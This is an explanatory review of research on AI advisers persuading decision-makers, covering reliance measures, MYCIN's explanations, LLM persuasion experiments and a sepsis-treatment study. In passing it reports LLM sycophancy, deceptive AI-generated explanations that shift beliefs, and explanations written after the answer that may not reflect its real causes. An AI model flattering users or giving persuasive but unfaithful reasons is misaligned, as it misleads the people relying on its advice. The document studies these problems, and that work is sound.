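# How AI advisers persuade decision-makers, and whether the trust they win is warranted

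## What persuasion, reliance and warranted trust mean, and how they are measured

An AI adviser is a computer system that recommends a decision to a person, called the decision-maker, who makes the final choice. Doctors use such systems to read scans, loan officers to score applicants, and recruiters to screen candidates. Researchers study what makes decision-makers follow advice, whether from a machine or another person, and whether they follow it when they should.

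Suppose a doctor reads a breast scan, judges a small shadow harmless and plans to send the patient home. Software analysing the same scan rates the shadow as probable cancer and recommends a biopsy, and nobody yet knows which of them is right.

A simple system can display a probability or highlight the part of the image that most influenced its result. A system built on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and can converse, explain and argue, can also cite studies, ask what the doctor saw, concede that a repeat ultrasound is enough for now, or withdraw its recommendation. The doctor can accept the recommendation, refuse it, ask for reasons, settle for the ultrasound, or supply a fact the software lacked, such as an identical shadow on a scan from five years ago.

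Some of these moves add new information about the shadow, but either side can also give way for no good reason. LLMs are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user whatever the evidence. People are prone to automation bias, a tendency to follow automated advice despite evidence against it. Counting who gave way is therefore a poor measure of whether the exchange helps the patient, which depends on whether the doctor gives way more often when the software is right than when it is wrong.

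Persuasion here means communication intended to change, without force, what someone believes or does. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI support for medical diagnosis, uses "persuasion" only for deliberate attempts and "influence" for any change that a system's output makes in the user's mind, including a change in confidence. For example, a probability displayed on its own can influence a doctor even if nobody intended to persuade them.

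Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons that they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that scrutiny by deceiving them. This distinction is harder to apply in practice than to state. If software that reads scans tells a doctor that most shadows of a certain shape prove malignant, the doctor can inspect that reason only if there is some way to check the claim.

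### Trust, reliance and what makes trust warranted

Reliance is acting on advice, whatever one thinks of the adviser. Trust is an attitude, the willingness to depend on an adviser when something is at stake. This distinction owes much to *Trust in automation* (2004), a standard review by the engineers Lee and See. It describes a chain in which beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Because trust is the attitude in this chain, it doesn't always lead to reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. People may also rely on advisers they distrust, as when a client follows a bank adviser's recommendation because it seems the best option available.

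Lee and See give examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. When applied to advice, the crew's error is called overreliance (accepting wrong advice) and the mill operators' error is called underreliance (rejecting right advice).

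Trust is calibrated when its level matches the adviser's reliability. Lee and See add resolution, which is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. A doctor who trusts a 95% accurate system and a 60% accurate one almost equally has poor resolution, and must be badly calibrated towards at least one.

Trust can also match reliability by luck. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines warranted trust by its cause. In the paper, a "contract" is an explicit statement of what people are trusting the model to do, such as classifying scans correctly or treating patients of different races alike. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can do what the contract states. Trust is warranted if that capability causes it, so that the trust would fall if the model were less capable.

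Their example of unwarranted trust is trust based on a polished interface. A company with a large budget tends to build both a better model and a better-looking interface, so good interfaces and good models go together. But a user who trusts the model because of its interface would go on trusting it if the model got worse and the interface stayed the same. That trust is unwarranted even while the model performs well and nobody is harmed.

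This is why trust can be calibrated without being warranted, although some writers use the terms interchangeably. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) makes the more general point that appropriate trust need not be warranted. For example, a doctor might expect scan software to be right nine times in ten because the hospital's logo is on it, and the software might in fact be right that often. The doctor's trust is calibrated but not warranted, because it would stay the same if a faulty update reduced the software's accuracy to seven in ten.

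Jacovi and colleagues see two main sources of warranted trust. A user can understand how the model reasons and find that it matches sound reasoning on the task, or can rely on the model's record on cases similar to those it will face, much as patients judge a surgeon by past results. Users who have no idea what sound reasoning on the task would look like can't use the first source, however simple the model is. Trust based on the record is only as good as the evaluation behind it.

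They also turn the definition into an experiment, in which researchers measure people's trust, change the model's real quality (by handicapping it or replacing it with an oracle that is always right), and measure the trust again. The size of the change in trust shows how much of it was warranted. The test is demanding because the change in quality is hidden, so people can respond only if they see some evidence of it. The clearest evidence is ground-truth feedback, which means learning the correct answer after a decision. This feedback isn't always available. For example, a doctor who sends the patient home may never find out what the shadow was.

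The definition also requires risk, so someone with nothing to lose from bad advice is not trusting the adviser. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. Much of the experimental literature is open to this criticism.

### The judge-adviser experiment

To find out whether advice changed a decision, an experimenter has to know what the decision would have been without it. The usual method is the judge-adviser experiment, in which the participant (the judge) gives a first answer, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. The analysis excludes cases where the first answer already matched the advice, because final agreement in those cases is no evidence of persuasion. In the remaining cases, R1 is the share of right advice that participants accept, and R2 is the share of wrong advice that they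 accept. Discrimination is R1 minus R2.

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) used this design to test 199 people on spotting fake hotel reviews. Each participant judged 16 reviews, which the researchers had chosen so that the software's advice was right on exactly half. Participants who saw only the advice switched to it 29.6% of the time when their initial answer was wrong and the advice was right, and kept their answer 71.9% of the time when it was right and the advice was wrong.

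Participants held out against wrong advice 71.9% of the time, so they gave in 28.1% of the time (R2). R1 was 29.6%, which puts discrimination at about 1.5 percentage points. Participants mostly kept their first answer, whether they or the adviser was right. Schemmer and colleagues interpreted the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, which seems too generous.

A second group also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the software's verdict. This group accepted right advice more often, at 38.9%, and its acceptance of wrong advice was not significantly different. Reported trust was nearly the same, at 4.45 on a seven-point scale without the highlighting and 4.40 with it, so the questionnaire alone would not have shown that the highlighting had an effect.

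*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) examined this gap between what people report and what they do. Its 298 participants imagined working in a university's student support office. They judged from grades and family background whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out, with the help of AI predictions, four of which were wrong. About half saw the prediction straight away, and the rest had to give a first answer before seeing it. All then filled in a questionnaire about their trust in the system.

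Reported trust correlated only weakly with how often participants agreed with the AI (r = 0.25) and, among those who answered before seeing its advice, with how often they switched to its answer (also r = 0.25). Trust accounted for about 6% of the variation in each rate, so a trust score is a poor guide to how often someone will follow the system. Participants who rated their own knowledge of the subject as low reported less trust but followed the advice about as often as everyone else.

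The experiment had a further result, which is awkward for the judge-adviser design. Researchers had proposed making people answer first as a cure for overreliance, and an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues had found that it worked. Spillner and colleagues found the reverse: participants who answered first accepted wrong predictions significantly more often than those who saw the prediction at once. The first answer is what makes persuasion visible, and asking for it may change how persuadable people are. (The stakes were imaginary and the fee was a flat £3, so on Jacovi and colleagues' view it is debatable how much trust was involved at all.)

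Algorithm aversion is the tendency to abandon a machine's advice after seeing it err, even when the machine still does better than the human alternative. Algorithm appreciation is the opposite tendency, to give advice more weight because it comes from a machine. Either tendency can shift acceptance of right and wrong advice in the same direction, so neither amounts to discrimination between the two.

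### What acceptance does to accuracy

Return to the scan. There are two options, biopsy or no biopsy, and the doctor and the software disagree, so exactly one of them is right. Let *a* be the probability that the software is right in a disagreement of this kind. The final decision can come out correct in two ways. Either the software is right and the doctor accepts, which happens with probability *a* × R1, or the software is wrong and the doctor refuses, which happens with probability (1 − *a*) × (1 − R2). Adding the two gives:

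**final accuracy = *a* × R1 + (1 − *a*) × (1 − R2)**

Some worked values:

| Software right in disagreements (*a*) | Right advice accepted (R1) | Wrong advice accepted (R2) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 80% | 62% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 30% | 77% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 80% | 44% |

If the software's advice is right 70% of the time (*a* = 0.7), a doctor who accepts half of the right advice and half of the wrong advice is correct 50% of the time. Accepting 80% of both raises accuracy to 62%. Accepting 80% of the right advice but only 30% of the wrong advice raises it to 77%, which is better than the 70% the doctor would get by always following the software.

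If both acceptance rates rise by the same amount *d*, the first term of the formula gains *a* × *d* and the second loses (1 − *a*) × *d*, so accuracy changes by *d*(2*a* − 1). Whether accuracy rises or falls depends only on whether the software is right in more than half of the disagreements. At *a* = 0.7, a rise of 30 points in both rates adds 12 points of accuracy. At *a* = 0.4, the same rise subtracts 6 points, and if the software is always wrong, each extra acceptance adds an error.

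If acceptance of right advice rises by *d*1 and acceptance of wrong advice rises by *d*2, the change is *a* × *d*1 − (1 − *a*) × *d*2. At *a* = 0.4, acceptance of right advice has to rise more than 1.5 times as much as acceptance of wrong advice for anyone to benefit.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, derive the same relation for people who cannot tell right advice from wrong. They show that such people, paired with an adviser that beats chance, can never do better on average than the adviser alone. Their version uses the adviser's accuracy over all cases. Questions about persuasion require its accuracy in the cases where person and adviser disagree, which can be very different. Suppose a doctor and a software adviser assess 100 patients. Both are right on 84 and both are wrong on two; only the software is right on six, and only the doctor on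 eight. The software is right on 90 of the 100 patients, but in only six of the 14 disagreements, so *a* is about 0.43. A doctor who deferred to it more often, without regard to the case, would do worse.

Something close to this happened with the hotel reviews. The advice was right half the time. Participants who saw the bare advice were right on 55.5% of reviews on their own, and on 53.9% after taking the advice into account.

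The formula counts every error equally, even though a missed cancer and an unnecessary biopsy do different amounts of harm. It also works only when there are exactly two options. With more than two, a doctor can reject wrong advice and still choose a wrong answer, and two parties who disagree may both be wrong.

Greater reliance can improve decisions without being warranted. Suppose a hospital gives the scan software a more attractive screen, and doctors' acceptance rises from 50% to 80% for right and wrong advice alike. With *a* at 0.7, accuracy in disagreements rises from 50% to 62%, and patients are better off. But doctors accepted more advice because of the screen, not because of the software's quality. If *a* were 0.4, the same screen would raise acceptance just as much, but accuracy would fall from 50% to 44%. Better outcomes are therefore weak evidence that the trust behind them is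 warranted.

Trust can be warranted even when discrimination is zero. A doctor might accept all of the software's advice because a sound trial showed that the software is right in 70% of its disagreements with doctors. That doctor does not tell right advice from wrong in individual cases, but the trust has the right kind of cause, since a worse trial result would have lowered it. Experiments can measure discrimination by comparing people's responses to right and wrong advice from one adviser, and warranted trust by comparing their responses to better and worse advisers, but few make both comparisons.

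### How far current systems move opinion

The best evidence on how persuasive current AI is comes from politics and charity. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading LLMs with human persuaders in text chats about British policy. The humans included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics, prepared in advance and could win cash prizes. The debaters shifted participants' views by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat on a neutral subject. The AI models shifted views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test with real money, an AI model raised donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

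The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. When the researchers limited it to human message length and typing speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted and about 12 when slowed down. The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, a shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9.

How much an AI changes people's opinions depends heavily on whether they discuss the subject with it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single openly persuasive conversation. An AI adviser in a clinic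 is probably closer to the open conversation, because the doctor sees its recommendation before deciding.

It is less clear whether people resist persuasion better when they know the AI is attempting it. *Just the Facts* (2026), a set of experiments on talking people out of conspiracy theories, found that announcing the intention did not detectably weaken the effect, whereas removing the AI's evidence and counterarguments weakened it sharply. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosure reduced persuasion on all 60 British policy issues it covered. Participants in that study saw the chatbot's exact instructions before the chat, which may explain the different results, though the topics also differed.

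These political experiments cannot measure R1 or R2, because a policy stance can't be scored as right or wrong. Nor can they measure truth advantage, which is how much more often an adviser persuades when arguing for a true answer than for a false one. Hackenburg and colleagues could, however, check individual claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05), and accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equal shifts in opinion. Doctors may screen medical claims better than the public screens policy claims. If they don't, an adviser that argues more will raise R1 and R2 together, and whether patients gain will depend on *a* alone.

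## Explanations that win acceptance, from expert systems to chatbots

Medical software gave reasons for its advice long before it could hold a conversation. In the early 1970s, researchers at Stanford University began building MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on which bacteria were probably causing an infection and which drugs to prescribe. It was an expert system, a program that draws conclusions by applying rules its builders collected from specialists. A typical rule listed a few findings about a patient or a bacterium, the conclusion they supported, and a number for how strongly they supported it.

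The explanations began as a debugging tool. As the builders recall in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The group then realised that showing the rule in English would help a doctor see why the program was asking a question. A 1973 essay by Gorry, who had worked on a kidney-disease program at M.I.T., encouraged them to go further. Gorry argued that a program must identify the facts and steps behind a conclusion so that an expert can correct them.

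Looking back, the builders gave five reasons for including explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Because doctors are morally and legally responsible for how they treat patients, the builders thought doctors had to understand a recommendation and sometimes needed persuading. The group later surveyed 200 physicians, who rated good explanations as the most important requirement for an acceptable program.

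In *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, the builders summarise an earlier list of design goals with a different emphasis. The aim was to give doctors enough of the program's reasoning that they "can decide whether to follow the recommendation". This can conflict with the aim of winning acceptance, because an explanation that helps a doctor decide will sometimes lead the doctor to reject the recommendation, which a designer who wants acceptance will count as a failure.

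MYCIN's users had two main commands, WHY and HOW. Scott, Clancey and colleagues reproduce a consultation in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. The program's fifteenth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor typed WHY. The program replied that the answer would help identify the bacterium's family, and listed the facts it had already established: the result of a staining test, the bacterium's rod shape, and its ability to grow with or without oxygen. It then displayed the rule that, if the infection had not begun in hospital, these facts were strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale) for the family that includes *E. coli*.

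Typing WHY again moved one step up the chain, to why the program needed the family. Typing HOW moved down the chain and showed where a fact had come from. The program had worked out the bacterium's use of oxygen from another rule. When asked about the staining result, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

Doctors could also type questions in ordinary English, such as why the program had ruled out streptococcus. To answer, the program searched its record of every goal it had pursued and every rule it had tried. For each rule that had failed, the record included the condition that was not met.

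MYCIN could not justify the rules themselves. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey describes discovering this when he tried to use the rules to teach medical students. One rule was never to prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a child under eight, because the drug settles in developing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. The program could display the rule but had no information about the reason for it.

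### The parts of an argument

In 1958 the philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided arguments into six parts, which make it easier to see what MYCIN lacked. Here they are for the tetracycline rule, applied to a six-year-old:

| Part | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The conclusion | Don't prescribe tetracycline for this patient |
| Data | The facts of the case | The patient is six years old |
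| Warrant | The rule that links the data to the claim | Children under eight shouldn't take tetracycline |
| Backing | The grounds for the warrant | The drug settles in developing bones and discolours the permanent teeth |
| Qualifier | How firmly the claim follows | Normally |
| Rebuttal | The conditions in which the claim fails | Unless the infection threatens the child's life and no other drug would work as well |

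The full recommendation is that this six-year-old patient shouldn't be given tetracycline unless the infection is life-threatening and no other drug would work as well. Children under eight shouldn't normally take tetracycline because it settles in developing bones and discolours the permanent teeth.

MYCIN could supply the claim, the data, the warrant and the qualifier, which it expressed as a number. It had no backing for the rule, which someone would need to work out the rebuttal. As Clancey observes, an infection might kill a child, while stained teeth won't, so a doctor who knows the rule's purpose can tell when to break it.

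Backing also seems to be the most persuasive part of an explanation. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) showed twenty practising auditors the conclusions of a simulated expert system for auditing, with three kinds of explanation. A trace gives the steps that led to the conclusion, as MYCIN's WHY and HOW did. A justification gives the grounds for a step, which is Toulmin's backing. A strategy explanation gives the overall plan, such as ruling out unsafe drugs before ranking the rest. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justification changed their attitudes most. Gregor and Benbasat likewise concluded in their research review, *Explanations from intelligent systems*, that explanations built on Toulmin's model should be more persuasive and win more trust.

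Ye and Johnson measured acceptance, so justifications that made auditors readier to believe both sound and unsound conclusions would have counted as a success. They expected their findings to hold in other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. But acceptance is least informative in those fields, because it is hard to tell whether the advice was right and therefore to calculate R1 and R2, the shares of right and wrong advice that people accept.

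A justification can satisfy people even when it is false. For example, Clancey writes that medical students learned to link low glucose in the spinal fluid to bacterial meningitis on the grounds that bacteria eat glucose. Biologists have since discredited that explanation. The association is still useful for diagnosis, and the false reason helps students remember it.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

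Researchers need tasks with known answers to find out whether acceptance is deserved. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) used two such tasks in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Half of their 320 participants read a table of personal details and judged whether the person earned more than a set amount. The other half judged whether a secondary school student had passed a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which was right in roughly 72–76% of the income cases and 67–69% of the student cases.

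In each task, a quarter of the participants saw the prediction alone. The rest also read a short argument for it, in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive wording. Each person judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether the answer was correct.

The researchers preregistered the hypotheses that more persuasive wording would lower accuracy, raise reliance and weaken the match between people's confidence and their accuracy. Neither accuracy nor its match with confidence differed significantly between the four groups. Reliance, measured as how often people gave the AI's answer, did differ, though not in the expected order. It was significantly higher with the neutral argument than with the prediction alone. The persuasive argument produced a similar rise that fell just short of significance. The effect was weaker with the extreme wording, perhaps because people found the exaggerated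 language unconvincing.

Marusich and colleagues then compared reliance on right and wrong predictions in exploratory analyses, which are weaker evidence because they were not preregistered. People followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, most clearly when they saw the prediction alone. Adding an argument raised reliance on wrong predictions as much as on right ones, and in some conditions more. That suggests the arguments made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, but the researchers report no significance test for this.

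In exploratory analyses, people who read the extreme wording took much longer to decide, even though timing started only once the whole text was on the screen. These analyses also found that about 30% of participants were more accurate than the AI when they saw the prediction alone and 31% when they saw the neutral argument, compared with 23% and 24% for the two persuasive versions. This difference was not statistically significant.

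Marusich and colleagues suggest that the extra reliance on wrong predictions may explain why accuracy stayed flat. The arithmetic supports this only in part. If an AI is right 70% of the time, raising reliance by ten points on right and wrong predictions alike should still add four points of accuracy. For accuracy to stay exactly level, reliance on wrong predictions would have to rise 2.3 times as much as reliance on right ones. Either that happened, or the rise in reliance was too small to have a detectable effect. The experiment also didn't ask people for an answer before showing them the AI's prediction, so its reliance rates are not quite R1 and R2, because they include cases where people would have agreed with the AI anyway.

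One possible reason an argument raises reliance on wrong predictions is that people treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of quality. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found evidence of this in experiments with 301 people. Participants read a question and an LLM's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The questions were multiple-choice items on academic subjects or short trivia questions, and the models are now old (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o).

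The researchers measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones by taking pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and calculating how often the right one received the higher estimate. Participants scored about 59–60%, where guessing would give 50%. The models' own internal probabilities, which participants never saw, put the right answer first in 75–78% of pairs. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers to doubt, and most of it was missing from the explanations.

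In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanation from question to question for each participant. Some explanations were a single sentence, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", and others gave a full rationale, typically about 60 to 115 words long. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (54% of pairs, compared with 57% for the single sentence).

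People also had less confidence in answers that began "I am not sure" than in those that began "I am sure". To simulate a model that conveys its uncertainty more accurately, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal probability. In that subset, people's confidence was better calibrated, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

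However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions became no more accurate. Most participants lacked the expertise to use the warning, since learning that answer A is doubtful does not show which of the other three options is correct. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, and the model would have been right on 39% of those questions.

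These explanations were all given in good faith, but people can also use an LLM to produce adversarial explanations, which argue for a conclusion the user knows is wrong. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines or trivia statements as true or false, showed them an AI's verdict, and let them revise their ratings. Wrong verdicts changed beliefs more when they came with an explanation, and deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. Some of the gap between deceptive and honest explanations could come from what people believed at the start, since someone who already believes a true headline can't change their rating much when the AI agrees.

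The participants did find explanations less credible when the reasons did not logically support the verdict. In Toulmin's terms, they could notice when a warrant failed to connect the data to the claim. Invented data are harder to notice because the argument can still be logical, so the reader has to know or look up whether the facts are real.

### Agreeing with the decision or with the reasons

A user can also agree with an adviser's conclusion but reject its reasons. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) separated agreement with the conclusion from agreement with the reasons. The 121 participants filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers.

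One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home and prepare a work presentation. For someone who valued kindness above achievement, the first adviser recommended the party because being there shows care. The second also recommended it, but because going would help the person's reputation. The third recommended staying at home, on the grounds that caring for a friend includes not overstretching oneself.

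Participants most often wanted to consult the third kind of adviser, which shared their reasons but recommended the other option. It received 40% of choices, compared with 31% for the adviser that matched them on both reasons and decision and 29% for the one that matched only on the decision. Perhaps people wanted an alternative that took their own values seriously. But the researchers inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire and never asked what the person would do, so some participants may have chosen this adviser simply because they preferred its recommendation.

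The preference weakened when Park and colleagues moved from advice to delegation. Participants considered new tasks, such as answering an apology or screening job applicants, and could decline to use any adviser. They did not reliably prefer any one kind of adviser. Participants declined in 12% of cases when the adviser would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message for them to check, and 38% when it would act for them.

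The dilemmas had no correct answers, so the experiment measured preference and could not show whether anyone accepted better advice. An adviser's reasons still matter, even when its recommendation is welcome, because they help the user predict what it will recommend next. An adviser that recommends going to a party for the sake of reputation may recommend skipping one where nobody influential will be present. The user can make that prediction only if the stated reasons are the ones that produce the advice.

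### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the answer. MYCIN's explanations were faithful by design, because the program took them from its record of the rules it had applied. But they were incomplete. Clancey notes that the order of the program's questions often depended on the order in which people had entered the rules, so the program had no medical reason to display for it.

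An LLM's explanation comes with no such guarantee. In the multiple-choice experiments, Steyvers and colleagues selected the option to which the model assigned the highest probability, and only then prompted the model to explain it. The explanation therefore could not have caused the answer. It might describe the causes correctly, but nothing in the procedure ensured that it would.

Marusich and colleagues also instructed their model to state its decision before explaining it. The model made the same prediction under neutral, persuasive and extremely persuasive instructions in 56 of 58 income cases and 55 of 58 student cases. The persuasive explanations were more forceful because the model was told to make them so, and the added force gave readers no information about whether the prediction was right.

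Park and colleagues' experiment gives a further reason for caution. For every dilemma, the researchers generated four arguments, one for each pairing of the two options with the two competing values. Human annotators could usually identify which option and value each argument favoured. When an LLM can argue clearly for either option on request, a clear argument is poor evidence of why it recommended one of them.

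None of these experiments tested faithfulness directly. When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the reasoning could at least have influenced the answer, but that order does not prove that the written steps determined it.

Human advisers have a similar problem. Clancey reports that doctors very often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct. Others gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken.

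Suppose software rates a shadow on a scan as probable cancer because of a faint mark left by the scanner at a hospital that serves high-risk patients. Its explanation, however, is that the shadow has an irregular edge. The doctor sees that the edge is irregular and knows that this is a warning sign. That is a good reason for a biopsy, even though the software's rating wasn't based on it, and the doctor's belief about this patient may be well founded.

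The doctor's trust in the software may still be misplaced, because the doctor now expects it to detect irregular edges in the next patient, and it may not. The software's rating is also difficult to correct. If the doctor finds that the edge is smooth, this removes the stated reason but not the scanner mark that produced the rating. By contrast, a doctor who corrected a staining result in MYCIN changed an input that the program's rules used.

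According to Jacovi and colleagues, trust in a model can be warranted by an understanding of how it reasons or by its record on similar cases. A user who relies on an unfaithful explanation lacks that understanding without knowing it. The model's record can still justify trust, with or without an explanation.

### The case for giving reasons

The best argument for explanations is that without them, a user has little way to judge a particular piece of advice. A doctor who sees only the word "biopsy" can weigh it against a first impression and the software's general record, but neither shows whether the software has misread this particular scan. The doctor has no way to find a mistake in the advice, and can accept correct advice only out of deference. Telling right advice from wrong would then depend entirely on what the doctor already knew.

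MYCIN's "You said so" is a small example of how reasons can help a user catch a mistake. A doctor who had entered the wrong staining result could trace the reasoning back to that answer, see the error and reject the conclusion. The recommendation alone would not have revealed the error.

The experiments described above were a hard test for this argument. In the study by Marusich and colleagues, all participants, including those who saw no text, had the same table of details as the model, so the text could add few new facts. Most participants in the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues lacked the knowledge to judge what they read. Nobody in either study could question the adviser. Explanations should help more when users have the expertise to assess them and evidence they can check.

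Gregor and Benbasat concluded that people won't use explanations that take too much effort to get, and that they benefit from explanations mainly when something looks wrong, when they want to learn, or when they need specific knowledge to solve the problem. A doctor who sees nothing odd in a wrong recommendation may never ask for the explanation that would expose the error.

The later history of the tetracycline rule supports the argument but also shows its limits. Since 1970, US drug labels had warned against giving any tetracycline-class antibiotic to children under eight because it could stain their teeth. One of those drugs, doxycycline, is the most effective treatment for Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection that kills more than a fifth of untreated patients, on average eight days after their first symptoms.

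Doctors knew that the warning against giving doxycycline to young children was about stained teeth, and they could easily have reasoned that death is worse. Yet many withheld the drug, according to a press release from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, *Misperceptions Keep Kids from Getting Lifesaving Treatment for Tickborne Diseases* (2015). Children under ten made up 6% of reported US cases of Rocky Mountain spotted fever and related infections between 2008 and 2012, but nearly a quarter of the deaths from Rocky Mountain spotted fever itself.

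Because the warning came with a reason, researchers could test whether that reason held for doxycycline. Their study, published 45 years after the warning first appeared, reviewed the records of more than 250 children on a Native American reservation where Rocky Mountain spotted fever was common. Dentists examined the children's permanent teeth without knowing who had taken doxycycline, and found no difference in colour, staining or enamel. The agency's guidance, *Clinical Care of Rocky Mountain Spotted Fever*, now makes doxycycline the first choice for patients of every age. The old rule was based on studies of earlier tetracyclines, and without such a study a doctor had no practical way to discover that their findings did not apply to a short course of doxycycline.

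## Accepting a recommendation in part: sepsis treatment and university admissions

A doctor can only accept or refuse a recommendation to do a biopsy, but many recommendations have several parts, and a decision-maker can accept some and reject others. One example is treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood pressure often falls, and doctors in intensive care raise it with intravenous fluids, vasopressors (drugs that tighten the blood vessels), or both. Excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm. Guidelines leave a lot to judgement, and doctors who see the same patient often choose quite different doses.

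The best-known AI system for this decision is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues developed from hospital records. It sorts patients into 750 groups with similar vital signs and test results. For each group, it uses past patients' outcomes to estimate how 25 treatment combinations (five levels of fluid by five of vasopressor) affect survival. It then recommends the combination with the highest estimated survival as the treatment for the next four hours.

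Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues rebuilt this system for *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) and tested it with 24 intensive-care clinicians from an American hospital group. Each clinician thought aloud on a video call while deciding how to treat four patients from real, anonymised records. They had no AI recommendation for the first patient and a text recommendation for the second. The third recommendation came with a chart of the five measurements that most influenced which group the system put the patient in. The fourth came with a chart that ranked five possible treatments and showed how often doctors had used each.

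The researchers picked moments when the AI Clinician disagreed with what doctors had most often done. Nobody knows which treatment was right at those moments, so the study could not measure R1 or R2, the shares of right and wrong advice that people accept. Instead, it measured how often clinicians chose the recommended treatment, which was about 42% of the time when they saw the recommendation and 33% when they didn't. They rated the advice as more useful when it came with the chart of measurements than when it came in words alone, but neither of the study's two charts made them noticeably more likely to follow it.

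### Negotiating with a system that can't answer

The recordings showed more than the agreement rate did. Sivaraman and colleagues sorted the clinicians into four groups by how they used the advice:

| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made every decision on their own assessment |
| Negotiate | 12 | Took parts of some recommendations and left the rest |
| Consider | 3 | Accepted a recommendation whole or overrode it |
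| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least some part of every recommendation |

Half of the clinicians negotiated, but the AI had no influence on 18 of their 36 decisions. Across all four groups, it had no influence on 45 of 72 decisions.

Negotiating took several forms. One clinician first followed a recommendation to start a vasopressor, then noticed that the patient had received no fluids and decided to give some too. Another already agreed with the AI about the treatment and was glad to let it set the exact volume because that left one less decision to make. A third did not object to the small dose of vasopressor that the AI recommended, but planned to give fluids first and add the drug if nothing improved within a couple of hours. Negotiators were more willing to defer to the AI when the patient seemed stable. They also rated its advice more useful than the other clinicians did (4.6 versus 2.8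 on a seven-point scale).

"Negotiation" is not quite the right word for this, since only the clinician could change position. One clinician looked at the chart of measurements and wondered why a low level of urea in the blood should favour fluids over vasopressors. The system could not answer, and the clinician rejected the advice. Studying the chart for longer would not have helped, because it showed why the AI Clinician had put the patient in a particular group, but not why fluids were the best treatment for that group.

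### Why clinicians dismissed advice, and what would earn their trust

Eleven of the 24 clinicians said they would want to examine the patient before deciding. They would raise the patient's legs to see whether the circulation responded to extra fluid, for instance, or look at the heart with ultrasound. The AI Clinician doesn't have the results of such tests, so a doctor at the bedside may be right to overrule it. In the study, however, the clinicians didn't have them either, and they based their choices on much the same numbers as the AI did.

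Some of the advice looked odd. The system's middle level of fluid was 75 ml over four hours, which one clinician compared to sprinkling water on the patient. The doses were low because the designers had divided past treatments into equal-sized groups, and patients had received little fluid in most four-hour periods.

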